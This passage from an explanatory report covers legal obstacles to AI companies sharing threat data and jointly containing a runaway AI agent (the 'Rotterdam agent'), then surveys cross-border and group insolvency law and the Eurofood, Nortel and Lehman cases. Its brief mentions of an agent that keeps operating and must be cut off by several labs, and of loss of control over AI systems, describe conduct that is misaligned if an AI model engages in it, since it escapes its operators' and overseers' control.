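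Others distrust the request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, said companies asking for both new regulation and an exemption want protection from new competitors. He was giving a personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Amodei does not want to rely on private agreements alone, though. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls regulating all US frontier companies the most effective method because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate.

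Amodei and those who see no need for a waiver are partly talking about different things. Lehane meant discussions about safety, whereas *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) interprets Amodei's request as covering joint limits on the pace of development. Kanter's assurance fits safety discussions well but does little to reassure companies that agree to slow down. An official's assurance also cannot prevent a private lawsuit. The Justice Department can review a planned collaboration in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it, but subscribers can still sue and recover three times their losses if they win.

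Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption. According to Asianet Newsable, which cites Bloomberg, it would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. In September, Bloomberg's source said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption covers only information sharing, so it would not cover a joint slowdown and probably would not cover an agreement among laboratories to cut off the same customer.

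### Threat data, live incidents and output

Competitors face the least legal risk when they exchange technical threat data. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of attack signatures and defensive measures was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They did not extend this assurance to sharing information about prices, customers or strategic plans.

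The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 put the protection into statute. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange indicators of a cyber threat or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate one. The traces that Hugging Face extracted in July are the sort of information the Act covers. It probably would not cover the Rotterdam agent, which did not break into any system and used accounts its owner had given it. Congress let the Act lapse in October 2025 and revived it the next month for only a short time, so a company that wants to rely on it in an emergency would first need to check that it is in force.

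The law on jointly containing a live incident is less explicit, but many of the companies involved would not be competitors. The laboratory, the software firm, the cloud company and the bank behind the Rotterdam agent mostly buy from and sell to one another. US courts generally judge agreements between suppliers and customers by their overall effect on competition, and stopping one faulty program for a weekend would probably not harm competition.

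If the program can switch models, two rival laboratories may have to refuse its requests as well as the Californian one. Rivals that agree to turn away a customer risk being accused of a boycott. The laboratories would have a good defence if they blocked only the faulty agent, only while the danger lasted, and let the German software firm back in once it had fixed the fault. If the agent was also breaking into other systems, the 2015 Act's protection for mutual help might apply. The laboratories would have far more trouble defending a demand that the German firm buy one of their safety products before it could return.

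The laboratories could avoid much of this risk by agreeing in advance only on how to warn one another, and leaving each to decide whether to refuse the agent. Mondaq similarly advises companies to define the collaboration narrowly, keep their decisions independent and limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information. But one laboratory may decide to wait until Monday, and the agent can keep running on that laboratory's model until then. An authority with power over all three laboratories could order them to act together, so they would not need to agree among themselves.

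Agreements to limit output have the weakest protection. The 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities of their models or release dates. Holland & Knight find only partial protection in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under this law, courts judge joint research ventures by their reasonableness, and damages are limited to actual losses if the companies have notified the government. Congress wrote it for companies that do research together, so an agreement to do less research would fit it awkwardly. European competition law also prohibits such agreements, and a US waiver would not exempt companies from it.

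An emergency stop can also become a limit on output. Suppose three laboratories each suspend a model on Friday because the models share a dangerous flaw. One laboratory has a fix by Monday, but the three agree to keep every model offline until all of them are fixed. If the repaired model is safe, the agreement no longer protects the public, and a customer could argue that it protects the two slower laboratories from losing business.

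### Trade secrets, liability and legal privilege

A company may withhold information even when antitrust law allows it to share. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information exchanges quickly lose their value if participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It also warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to formal reporting duties.

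An agent's logs can reveal how its maker writes instructions, which tools it uses and what an unreleased model can do. US law protects such trade secrets only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A company can share its logs under a confidentiality agreement, but negotiating one during an incident takes time. The Forum has already set up legal safeguards for its members' intellectual property. Hugging Face is not a member, so it could not have used them in July.

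Liability is a more direct deterrent, because a frank report can help plaintiffs. SAFE's draft has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. A member that publishes preliminary facts within 30 days may not yet understand the cause, and a plaintiff could quote its account in court. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been very little pushback, which is encouraging, but supporting a draft is easier than submitting the first embarrassing report. The 2015 Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing threat data, but not from lawsuits over the incident itself.

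In a commentary for SC Media, two founders of AIUC, a company that works on insurance for AI agents, suggest letting security teams report what an agent did and which safeguards failed without naming their company. Anonymous reports would suit sharing lessons after an incident, but they would not work during a live one, when the recipient needs to know whom to call.

Legal privilege gives lawyers another reason for caution. US courts generally protect confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, but the company can lose this protection by sharing them with outsiders. After a breach, lawyers often commission the forensic investigation in the hope that its findings will be protected too. In 2020, however, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give its forensic investigators' report to customers who were suing over a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned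 much the same report without a lawsuit. Lawyers who know of that ruling may tell engineers to write little down and send nothing to other companies.

The 2015 Act preserves privilege and trade-secret protection when a company gives threat data to the federal government, but that provision does not cover data given to a rival or a victim. Privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so a company can tell a victim which accounts its agents used and whether the agents are still running, while keeping its lawyers' views on fault confidential. OpenAI shared facts of this kind on 20 July when it asked Hugging Face to replace stolen credentials.

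## Cross-border insolvency: main and secondary proceedings

The agreements among AI companies don't settle who leads when several of them must act at once. Insolvency law does settle who leads when a company fails while doing business in several countries. A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. Each creditor then has a reason to move first. The first to get a court order and seize the company's trucks may recover everything it is owed and leave nothing for the others. This race also makes the business worth less to a buyer, because a factory without trucks can't deliver its goods.

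Within one country, a collective proceeding stops creditors from racing to seize an insolvent company's property by imposing a stay, or temporary legal freeze, on seizures. A court takes control of the property, or supervises the directors who keep it, and usually appoints an insolvency practitioner to rescue the business or sell it. The practitioner then pays creditors in an order fixed by law. But a court's orders normally have no force abroad. If the company has a warehouse in a second country, creditors can keep seizing the stock until a court there stops them.

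### One proceeding for the world or one for each country

Under universalism, a single court in the company's home country would deal with all its property worldwide under that country's law. The insolvency practitioner could sell the business as a whole, and creditors of the same rank would receive the same share wherever they lived. But a warehouse worker who had never dealt with anyone abroad would depend on a foreign court, and foreign law might rank her unpaid wages much lower than her own country's law does. The home country would also have to be easy to identify and hard to change, or companies would pick whichever suited them.

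Under territorialism, each country deals with whatever property is on its soil. Local creditors keep the protection of their own law, and no court has to trust another. But a business that only works as a whole is sold in pieces. How much creditors recover also depends on where the property was on the day the company failed, and directors can exploit this by shipping goods across a border the week before.

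States found it hard to agree on rules for cross-border insolvency. According to the article *The European Insolvency Regulation 2000*, the drafters of the 1968 Brussels Convention, a treaty on court judgments, left insolvency out because there was no consensus on the essential principles. The European Union did not adopt its first regulation on the subject until 2000.

As a compromise, the European Union's insolvency regulation lets one main proceeding reach a company's property in every member state and lets other states open narrower proceedings over local property. The current version, *Regulation (EU) 2015/848 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), applies in every member state except Denmark. It excludes banks, insurers and investment firms.

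### The centre of main interests

The main proceeding opens in the state where the debtor has its centre of main interests. Article 3 defines this as the place where the debtor regularly administers its interests, and third parties must be able to ascertain it. A lender needs to know before it lends which country's law will apply if the borrower fails. A villa abroad where directors secretly took every decision would therefore be unlikely to qualify.

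The Regulation presumes that a company's centre is at its registered office unless someone proves otherwise. The presumption does not apply if the company moved its registered office to another member state in the three months before the request to open the proceeding. The court must then find the centre from the facts. According to a recital, lawmakers wanted to discourage forum shopping, in which a party moves assets or proceedings to another state to gain an advantage over the general body of creditors.

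The court must check its own jurisdiction even if nobody raises the point, and its judgment must state whether the proceeding is a main one. The debtor or any creditor may challenge that finding.

### Automatic recognition

Once the judgment takes effect at home, it has the same effect in the other member states without an application to a local court. The practitioner needs only a certified copy of her appointment, and perhaps a translation, to begin collecting the company's property there, and she may take it out of the country. A creditor that seizes property abroad after the proceedings open must hand over what it obtained.

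The practitioner must follow local law, for instance on how to hold an auction, and she cannot use force without an order from a local court, even if someone blocks her from entering a warehouse.

Recognition also depends on people finding out about the proceeding. A customer who pays the company instead of the practitioner does not have to pay again if he was unaware of the proceeding. The law presumes he was unaware if he paid before the practitioner published a notice in his country. Member states must keep public insolvency registers, which anyone can search through a single European portal.

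The main exception protects creditors with rights over specific property. A bank with a mortgage on a building in another member state can still enforce it, because the main proceeding does not affect that right. Employment contracts also stay under their own governing law. A state may refuse to recognize the proceeding if the effects would be "manifestly contrary" to its public policy, especially its fundamental principles or people's constitutional rights.

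### Secondary proceedings and how to avoid them

Another member state may open a secondary proceeding only if the company has an establishment there, meaning a place of operations where it carries on more than passing economic activity with people and assets, or did so in the three months before the request for the main proceeding. A warehouse with twenty staff would qualify, but a bank account would not. The secondary proceeding follows local law and covers only property in that state. The local court does not re-examine the company's insolvency if the main court already had to establish it.

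Local creditors may want a secondary proceeding because it applies their own country's ranking of debts. The main practitioner can also request one, for example when a building abroad is mortgaged. The main proceeding cannot affect that mortgage, but a proceeding under local law may be able to delay its enforcement.

After a secondary proceeding opens, the main practitioner loses direct control over the local property but keeps several rights over what happens to it. The most powerful is her right under Article 46 to have the local court suspend the sale of assets for up to three months. The court can renew the suspension, and it may refuse her request only if a suspension would manifestly be of no interest to the main proceeding's creditors, though it can require her to protect the local creditors' interests. She can also propose a restructuring plan where local law allows one, and she receives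 any money left after the local practitioner has paid every claim admitted in the secondary proceeding.

A secondary proceeding means paying for a second set of practitioners, lawyers and hearings, so Article 36 offers a way to avoid one. The main practitioner can give an undertaking to distribute the local property as local law would have required in a secondary proceeding. The known local creditors vote on the undertaking under the majority rules that their country uses for restructuring plans. Once they approve it, anyone who wants a secondary proceeding has 30 days to ask for one. At the practitioner's request, the court must refuse if it is satisfied that the undertaking adequately protects local creditors' general interests. If the practitioner breaks the undertaking, he or she is liable for the damage.

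### A company with property in two states

Suppose a bicycle maker has its registered office and factory in member state A and a staffed warehouse in member state B. Its property in A is worth €6 million and the stock in B €4 million. It owes €20 million in total: €4 million to a bank, €1 million in wages to the warehouse staff and €15 million to other creditors. No creditor has a mortgage. A's law ranks all these debts equally, while B's law ranks wages first. A secondary proceeding in B would cost €300,000. For simplicity, the main proceeding costs nothing.

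| What happens | Bank (owed €4m) | Warehouse staff (owed €1m) | Other creditors (owed €15m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stay in B, and the bank seizes the stock first | €4m (100%) | €0.38m (37.5%) | €5.63m (37.5%) |
| Main proceeding only | €2m (50%) | €0.5m (50%) | €7.5m (50%) |
| Main and secondary proceedings | €1.83m (45.8%) | €1m (100%) | €6.87m (45.8%) |
| Main proceeding with an undertaking | €1.89m (47.4%) | €1m (100%) | €7.11m (47.4%) |

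Without a stay in B, the bank takes all the stock and leaves €6 million for debts of €16 million. The main proceeding prevents this by giving the practitioner in A control of all €10 million from the moment it opens. If the bank seizes the stock the next day, the bank must give it back. A seizure the day before the opening is harder to undo, because the practitioner would have to show that the law lets her reverse it.

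If B opens a secondary proceeding, its own practitioner takes over the €4 million of stock and pays €300,000 in costs and €1 million in wages, which leaves €2.7 million. With the €6 million in A, there is €8.7 million for the remaining debts of €19 million. The Regulation lets every creditor claim in both proceedings, but a creditor that has received a dividend in one gets nothing more in the other until creditors of the same rank there have received the same percentage of their claims. The undertaking gives the staff the same €1 million and saves the €300,000, so the other creditors receive slightly more.

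A stay can also protect a sale. Suppose a buyer offers €12 million for the whole business, but the practitioner in B has arranged to auction the stock on Friday. The practitioner in A can have the auction suspended while she negotiates. If the sale goes through, the bank and the other creditors receive about 56% even after paying for the secondary proceeding. The staff gain nothing from the delay, since the auction would have paid them in full, so B's court might demand a guarantee for them.

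### Eurofood: two courts, each claiming the main proceeding

The arrangement depends on there being only one main proceeding. In 2004, under the earlier regulation, courts in Dublin and Parma each decided that they had the main proceeding for Eurofood IFSC Ltd, an Irish company that arranged finance for its sole owner, the Italian food group Parmalat. Parmalat had entered a special insolvency procedure in Italy on 24 December 2003, with Enrico Bondi as administrator.

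On 27 January 2004 Bank of America asked the Irish High Court to wind up Eurofood. The court appointed Pearse Farrell as provisional liquidator the same day and gave him control of the company's assets. On 9 February an Italian minister placed Eurofood under Bondi's administration as well. Farrell learned on Friday 13 February that the Parma court had scheduled a hearing for Tuesday 17 February. On 20 February the court held that Eurofood's centre of main interests was in Italy.

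Eurofood had its registered office in Dublin and, on the Irish account, managed its affairs there in a way that outsiders could see. The case for Italy was that real power over the company lay there, because Parmalat appointed its directors and controlled its policy. In March the Irish High Court held that its own proceeding was the main one and had begun on 27 January. It also refused to recognise the Parma decision because of how the Italian court had conducted its hearing.

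The European Court of Justice ruled on the dispute in *Eurofood IFSC Ltd* (2006). It held that a parent company's control is not enough to move a subsidiary's centre of main interests away from its registered office. That requires objective facts that outsiders can ascertain, such as the subsidiary being a "letterbox" company with no business in the country where it is registered. Each company in a group therefore has its own centre, so the insolvency of a whole group is a separate problem.

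The Court also held that once one state has opened a main proceeding, courts elsewhere must recognise it and may not review whether the first court had jurisdiction. Anyone who thinks the first court was wrong has to challenge the decision in that court's own country. Appointing a provisional liquidator counts as opening a proceeding if it removes the debtor's power to manage its assets. So Farrell's appointment on 27 January came first, even if the Italian proceeding is counted from the minister's decision almost two weeks later.

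This leaves the public-policy exception as the only real ground for refusing recognition. According to the Court, a state may refuse if the decision to open proceedings flagrantly breached someone's right to be heard. Urgency can justify a shorter procedure, but the people affected must still have a real chance to contest the decision. The court considering recognition also can't insist on its own country's idea of a proper oral hearing.

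In *Re Eurofood IFSC Ltd (Companies Acts 1963-2005) (No. 2)* (2006), the Supreme Court of Ireland dismissed Bondi's appeal on 3 July 2006 and confirmed that Eurofood's main centre was in Ireland. More than 29 months had passed since Farrell's appointment. The Irish court had asked the European Court for an accelerated procedure, but the European Court's president refused.

The first-to-open rule provides certainty, but it can leave a wrong decision in place. If every court could check the first court's reasoning, Dublin and Parma could have gone on disagreeing indefinitely. Creditors can no longer gain by seizing the stock first, but someone who prefers Irish law to Italian law may still gain by getting to an Irish judge before anyone gets to an Italian one. The 2015 Regulation reduces this danger by requiring courts to check their jurisdiction and allowing any creditor to challenge it. These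 safeguards don't help much if an appeal takes a year and the practitioner sells the company in the meantime.

### The 1997 Model Law

Outside the EU, no treaty on this scale exists, and most cooperation rests on national law. On 30 May 1997, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency, a template that countries can copy into their own legislation, with changes. It keeps the idea of a centre of main interests but not automatic recognition, so a foreign practitioner has to apply to a local court.

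The court then classifies the foreign proceeding. If the proceeding is in the country where the debtor has its centre, the court recognises it as a main proceeding. If the debtor has only an establishment there, the court recognises it as "non-main", which corresponds to the EU's secondary proceeding. If the debtor has neither, the application fails. In 2007 a New York judge refused to recognise Cayman Islands proceedings over two failed Bear Stearns hedge funds, because the funds were registered in Cayman but had no employees or managers there.

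Recognition as a main proceeding brings an automatic stay. Creditors must stop their individual lawsuits and seizures against the debtor's property in the recognizing country, and the debtor can no longer sell or transfer that property. Local law may add exceptions. If the proceeding is non-main, there is no automatic stay, and the judge decides what protection to grant.

Suppose state B in the bicycle example were outside the EU and had enacted the Model Law. The practitioner from A would apply for recognition there, and the bank could seize the €4 million of stock in the weeks before the decision. To prevent this, she can ask for interim relief when she applies. If the need is urgent, the judge can freeze seizures or put someone in charge of the stock until the decision. Under the EU Regulation, a temporary administrator can similarly ask for protective measures in other member states before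 a main proceeding opens.

Under the public-policy exception in Article 6 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, as in the EU, a court may refuse to act only if the result would be "manifestly contrary" to its country's public policy. A ranking of debts that differs from the local one would not normally be enough.

The Model Law protects local proceedings more than the EU Regulation does. Even after a court has recognised a foreign main proceeding, its country may open a local one. The debtor needs only to have assets there, so a bank account could be enough. If a local proceeding is already running when the foreign practitioner applies for recognition, recognition does not trigger the automatic stay. The Model Law also has no equivalent of the European Court of Justice. If Dublin and Parma had been in countries linked only by the Model Law, each could have kept calling its own proceeding the main one,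 and courts in third countries would have had to choose between them.

UNCITRAL lists 62 states, covering 65 jurisdictions, that have based legislation on the Model Law. Seventeen of them are African states that did so through a single regional act in 2015. The list includes the United States, Japan and Brazil but not China, India, Germany or France. UNCITRAL warns that countries have departed from the text to varying degrees. South Africa's version, for example, applies only to countries that its justice minister has designated, and for many years the minister designated none.

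Enactment can also be slow. Australia passed its law in 2008, six years after the first official proposal, according to Hall & Wilcox's *UNCITRAL Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency continues to be adopted* (2025). The law firm thought Malaysia might also need several years, but UNCITRAL lists Malaysia's legislation under 2025, the year the firm was writing.

Because countries have adopted different rules, recognition is not always reciprocal. Since the United Kingdom left the EU regime, a German practitioner has been able to apply in London under the British version of the Model Law, but an English practitioner who wants to act in Berlin has to rely on German national law. Even where a court recognises a foreign proceeding, it may still not enforce the judgments that come out of it. *A Global Guide to Cross Border Insolvency*, from CAIRP, the Canadian professional body for insolvency practitioners,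 gives as examples orders that approve a restructuring plan or reverse a transaction. UNCITRAL wrote a second model law to deal with such judgments. Within the EU, the Regulation already makes their recognition automatic.

### The duty to cooperate

Recognition establishes who leads, but it doesn't get two practitioners to exchange lists of creditors or two judges to avoid contradictory orders. Articles 41 to 44 of the EU Regulation turn this work into a legal duty:

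| Who must cooperate | What the duty includes | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners with each other (Art. 41) | Sharing relevant information as soon as possible, exploring a rescue, coordinating the sale or use of assets | Rules of each proceeding; protection of confidential information |
| Courts with each other (Art. 42) | May communicate directly, coordinate hearings and appointments, or appoint an independent person to help | Rules of each proceeding; the parties' procedural rights; confidentiality |
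| Practitioners with foreign courts (Art. 43) | Cooperating and communicating by any appropriate means | Rules of each proceeding; conflicts of interest |

Under Article 44, courts may not charge one another for cooperation or communication. The practitioner in a secondary proceeding must also give the main practitioner an early chance to make proposals about the local assets. The Model Law likewise requires courts and practitioners to cooperate with their foreign counterparts "to the maximum extent possible".

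In practice, the participants often write a case-specific agreement, usually called a protocol. In draft guidance on cooperation, UNCITRAL (2009) collected examples ranging from written agreements with court approval to oral arrangements between the parties. These agreements cover matters such as which court decides what, how stays work, what language people will use and who pays. One court may also agree to "deferral", leaving certain questions for another court to decide.

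A protocol can work well without a statutory duty behind it. When the publisher Maxwell Communication Corporation failed in December 1991, before the EU rules or the Model Law existed, a New York court and a London court each had a full proceeding over it. Most of its assets were in the United States and most of its debts were in Britain. The two judges approved a protocol that divided the work between the English administrators and an examiner appointed in New York, and the two sides then produced a coordinated plan for paying creditors.

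In Eurofood, cooperation failed even though the regulation already required practitioners to cooperate. According to the Irish Supreme Court's questions to the European Court of Justice, the applicant in Parma refused to give the provisional liquidator the essential papers, despite requests and an order from the Parma court. The duty applied between practitioners in main and secondary proceedings, but Farrell and Bondi each claimed to be running the main one, so it was unclear what each owed the other. The 2015 Regulation improves on this by extending the duty to courts, including a court that has only received a request to open a proceeding. Judges in Dublin and Parma would now have to cooperate while they were still deciding which proceeding was the main one.

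The general evidence on how well the system works is favourable but thin. In 2012 the European Commission concluded that the first regulation was generally functioning well, although it wanted improvements. Parry and Omar (2016), in *Reimagining Rescue*, write that the division into main and secondary proceedings was "not always convenient" and led practitioners to devise ways of moving a company's centre, but they still consider it a great improvement on the earlier rules. Neither judgment is based on figures for how often practitioners withheld information or how much money creditors saved. Such figures would be hard to collect because there is little record of conversations that did not happen.

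The bicycle example shows the reason for the conflict-of-interest limit. Suppose two truckloads of stock left B for A just after the secondary proceeding opened. The practitioner in B can claim the stock back, which makes him the main practitioner's opponent in that dispute. It is fair to expect him to tell her what is in the warehouse, but not how strong his lawyers think the claim is. The limit also gives a reluctant practitioner an excuse not to cooperate, because he will usually be the first to judge whether a conflict exists.

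Incompatible local law can also delay communication between courts. If B's procedural rules forbid a judge to discuss a case without the parties present, the judge there cannot simply call the judge in A, and a hearing with both sides on the line may take a week to arrange. Cost matters most in small cases. Courts may not bill each other, but practitioners and translators still charge for their time, which reduces what creditors receive. In a case with €200,000 of assets, a protocol negotiated by two law firms might cost more than it saves.

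The articles on cooperation set no penalty for a practitioner who ignores them, so any sanction has to come from national law or the court that appointed him. Lawmakers did set binding rules for the most important decisions. The main practitioner can demand a suspension of the sale, the local practitioner must hand over any surplus, and whoever gives an undertaking is liable if it is broken.

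## Insolvency of company groups: linked proceedings and coordinators

The main practitioner's powers over secondary proceedings cover only one company, and nobody has similar powers over a whole group. Under the Eurofood ruling, each company has its own centre of main interests, so a parent and its twenty subsidiaries can end up in twenty-one separate main proceedings.

### Why the companies stay separate

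A business that looks like a single company to customers may legally consist of hundreds. UNCITRAL's guide to group insolvency (2012) describes researchers who tried to map large British-based multinationals from their 1979 accounts. They had to give up on two of the largest, which had 1,200 and 800 subsidiaries.

Businesses split into separate companies for many reasons. A group can put a risky activity into its own company, so that people the activity injures cannot claim against the rest of the group. It can sell a minority share in one part to outside investors, or give a lender first claim on one company's property. Some countries require foreign businesses to operate through a local company, and tax rules often reward splitting up.

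These arrangements would be pointless if a court pooled all the group's property when the group failed. Kokorin (2023), in *Intra-group financing and enterprise group insolvency*, explains that creditors have claims only against the company they dealt with, and that each company's insolvency practitioner acts for that company's creditors. The traditional rule is one debtor, one estate, one proceeding, one court and one practitioner. Brazil is an exception, since its courts often pool a whole group's property without clear statutory authority.

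Handling each company alone can destroy value, though. Suppose a bicycle group has a factory company in state A, a company in state B that owns the brand, and a sales company in state C. Three practitioners selling separately would raise €10 million in total. A buyer offers €13 million for everything, because the brand is worth more with a factory attached.

| Company | Debts | Sold alone | Joint sale, divided by stand-alone value | Joint sale, same percentage for every creditor |
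|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory company (A) | €10m | €5m (50%) | €6.5m (65%) | €6.84m (68.4%) |
| Brand company (B) | €4m | €3m (75%) | €3.9m (97.5%) | €2.74m (68.4%) |
| Sales company (C) | €5m | €2m (40%) | €2.6m (52%) | €3.42m (68.4%) |

The joint sale can make all the creditors better off, but only if the practitioners agree on how to divide the money. If they pay every creditor the same percentage, the brand company's creditors do worse than if their practitioner had sold the brand alone. That practitioner would be right to refuse, and she could prevent the joint sale by selling the brand to a competitor.

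### The 2015 Regulation's group rules

The European Union's 2015 Regulation covers groups in Articles 56 to 77. Under Article 56, the three practitioners have much the same duty to cooperate as they would in a single company's case, except where cooperation would create a conflict of interest. They must also consider whether they can restructure the companies together. If their national rules allow it, they can divide up tasks or give one of them extra powers. The courts must also cooperate, as they must in a single company's case. Each proceeding pays its own costs.

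Article 60 lets the factory's practitioner ask the court in B to suspend the sale of the brand for up to three months, which the court can extend to six. She must show that a restructuring plan has a reasonable chance of success, needs the pause, and would benefit the brand company's creditors. This test is much harder to meet than the one for suspending a sale in a single company's secondary proceeding.

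If this is not enough, any of the practitioners can ask a court to open "group coordination proceedings". The request must name a coordinator, outline the coordination plan, and estimate the costs and each company's share. The court must be satisfied that coordination would help and that no creditor of a participating company is likely to lose money as a result before it notifies the other practitioners by registered letter.

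Practitioners have 30 days to object to the proposed coordinator or to their own company's inclusion. A practitioner who objects to inclusion stays out and pays nothing, but may ask to join later. If practitioners apply to courts in different countries, the court that received the first request takes the case, unless two-thirds of all the group's practitioners agree in writing on another court.

The coordinator cannot be one of the practitioners and must be independent of them, the companies and the companies' creditors. The coordinator draws up a plan for the group, mediates disputes and attends creditors' meetings. The coordinator can also request information, and can ask a court to pause a participating company's proceeding for up to six months if the pause is necessary for the plan and would benefit that company's creditors. The coordinator may not recommend merging the companies' estates.

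A coordinator cannot order anyone to carry out the plan. The practitioners must consider it, and one who departs from it must give reasons to the coordinator and to whomever she reports to under national law, such as her court or creditors. In the bicycle group, a coordinator might recommend the €13 million sale, with the proceeds divided according to stand-alone value. The brand company's practitioner could still refuse, but she would have to explain why her creditors should accept 75% instead of 97.5%. She would not have to give reasons if she had opted out at the start, before anyone had written a plan.

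At the end, the coordinator sends the practitioners a final bill with each company's share. If none of them objects within 30 days, the bill counts as agreed, subject to the court's confirmation. Otherwise the court decides. A coordinator who expects to exceed the estimate significantly must first get the court's approval.

### The 2019 Model Law

UNCITRAL's 1997 Model Law deals only with a single debtor. According to Kokorin, its drafters regarded groups as "a stage too far". In 2019 UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Enterprise Group Insolvency, which countries can enact alone or with the 1997 law.

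UNCITRAL's *Draft model law on enterprise group insolvency* coordinates a group's insolvency through the main proceeding of one member. That proceeding becomes a "planning proceeding" if other members join it to work out a common solution, the first member is likely to be essential to that solution, and the court appoints a "group representative". The solution can be to rescue, sell or liquidate all or part of the group. In the bicycle group, the factory company's proceeding could become the planning proceeding, and its court could appoint a group representative to negotiate the €13 million sale.

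The group representative can ask courts in other countries to recognise the planning proceeding. The application must state that the proceeding is likely to increase the companies' combined value. In urgent cases, a court can halt seizures or protect perishable goods before it decides on recognition. INSOL Europe, an association of insolvency specialists, treats the group representative as the counterpart of the EU's coordinator. The representative has stronger tools than the coordinator because a court can also entrust property to the representative or approve new funding.

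The draft keeps the courts' duty to cooperate "to the maximum extent possible" from the 1997 Model Law and extends it to cooperation with the group representative. Courts may also hold joint hearings or appoint the same practitioner for several companies. But under the draft, a judge does not give up any authority or decide any matter by communicating with a foreign court.

Joining the planning proceeding is voluntary, and a company can leave at any stage. Its home country's courts can also forbid it to join. *UNCITRAL Model Law* (Zucker, Burke and colleagues, 2019) lists fewer local proceedings and protection for creditors among the law's goals. To achieve both, the planning proceeding can treat foreign creditors as their own country's law would have treated them, similar to the undertaking in the EU rules.

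### How often anyone has used these rules

The EU's group coordination proceedings have had little success. *CERIL Statement 2021-2 on EU group coordination proceedings* (Geroldinger, Mailly and colleagues, 2021) drew on a literature review and interviews with practitioners, and found no significant case in about four years. *Group Coordination Proceedings under the Recast EIR in practice* (Pepels, 2023) also reports that nobody had used them. The European Commission must report to the European Parliament on how the Insolvency Regulation is working, and *Seven suggestions to strengthen the EU Insolvency Regulation* (Wessels, 2025) warned that time was running out.

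The Model Law's record is no better. Kokorin reports that no country had enacted it by June 2023. But the British government announced the next month that it intended to enact it at the earliest opportunity.

Kokorin cites the German and Spanish commentators Thole and Dueñas, who criticized the coordinator's weak position, the ease of opting out and the risk of forum shopping before the EU rules took effect. The rules also leave a coordinator little to do. Practitioners willing to follow a common plan can agree on one under Article 56 without paying a coordinator, and those who are unwilling can stay out. A coordinator helps mainly when practitioners want a deal but don't trust one another to draft it. That must happen sometimes, but finding out whether it is true of a particular group takes a court application and at least a month.

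Practitioners may still be meeting the basic duty to cooperate. A telephone call can be enough, and courts don't record those calls, so nobody has a comparable count of how often practitioners cooperate.

Practitioners have relied on protocols in the largest group failures. Besides Maxwell's, Kokorin lists early ones for the property developer Olympia and York and the computer maker Commodore. Protocols usually also preserve each court's jurisdiction, according to the clauses that UNCITRAL compiled in 2009. Practitioners tried protocols on a much larger scale at Nortel and Lehman Brothers.

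### Nortel: sell first, argue later

Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, sought creditor protection in Canada, the United States and Britain on 14 January 2009. Courts in Toronto and Delaware almost immediately approved a protocol that let the two judges communicate and hold joint hearings.

Nortel had organised its business by product line. A single line might use patents registered to the Canadian parent, engineers employed in Britain and customers of the American subsidiary, so no insolvency practitioner could sell a whole line alone. In June 2009 the three sides agreed to sell the lines jointly, put the proceeds in escrow (an account none of them could withdraw from alone) and decide later who owned what. The sales went well, and in 2011 a group of companies including Apple and Microsoft paid $4.5 billion for the remaining patents.

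About $7.3 billion was then in escrow, and the agreement did not say how to divide it. The Canadian side claimed roughly $6 billion, arguing that the parent owned the patents. The American side claimed more than $5 billion, because its subsidiary held exclusive rights to use them in the most valuable market. Several attempts at mediation failed. The British administrators wanted arbitration, but the courts in Delaware and Toronto found that the parties had not agreed to arbitrate.

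In May 2014 the two judges opened a joint trial in courtrooms linked by video. They heard the same witnesses, conferred, and published separate decisions on the same day, 12 May 2015. Both divided the money largely in proportion to the valid claims against each company, a method neither the Canadian nor the American side had asked for. Appeals followed, and the parties settled in October 2016. The Canadian companies received about 57%, the main American company 24%, and the British company most of the rest.

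By then the fees of lawyers, accountants and other advisers had reached nearly $2 billion worldwide, according to press estimates. That is more than a quarter of the sum in dispute, though the fees also covered almost eight years of other work, including the sales. The linked trial did prevent the worst outcome, in which two courts award the same money to different people. But the protocol only let the judges communicate and gave them no rule for dividing the money. A formula agreed in 2009, when nobody yet knew how much the patents would sell for, might have saved years of litigation. Negotiating it might equally have delayed the sales.

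### Lehman: a protocol without London

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in New York on 15 September 2008 with $639 billion of assets. The group had nearly 3,000 companies in about fifty countries, and about 75 separate insolvency proceedings followed. Its traders had worked as if the group were a single firm. A deal agreed in London might be recorded in the accounts of a company in another country, and head office in New York managed cash for the whole group.

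The American side proposed a protocol for the whole group, and the New York court approved it in June 2009. Practitioners in Germany, Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia and the Netherlands were among those who signed. The signatories promised to share information, preserve assets and look for a common way to settle the companies' claims against one another. By its own terms, the protocol was a statement of intentions and guidelines, so a signatory who broke a promise faced no penalty.

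The most important absentee was Lehman Brothers International (Europe), the group's main European trading company, whose administrators, from the accounting firm PwC in London, did not sign. They had reason to be cautious, because about $8 billion had gone from London to New York in the usual sweep of cash to head office in the last days before the collapse, and it did not come back. English administrators must act for their own company's creditors, and this company had large claims against the companies that were proposing to cooperate. A non-binding protocol would not have stopped the administrators from pursuing those claims, but it would have offered them little that they could not negotiate bilaterally, and they later settled with the American companies that way.

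Staying out does not seem to have hurt the London creditors. The company eventually paid its ordinary creditors in full and had billions of pounds left over, while creditors of the New York parent recovered far less. This was because the London company turned out to have more assets than debts, not because of the refusal. The case shows that a creditor's recovery can depend heavily on which company in a group it happened to deal with.

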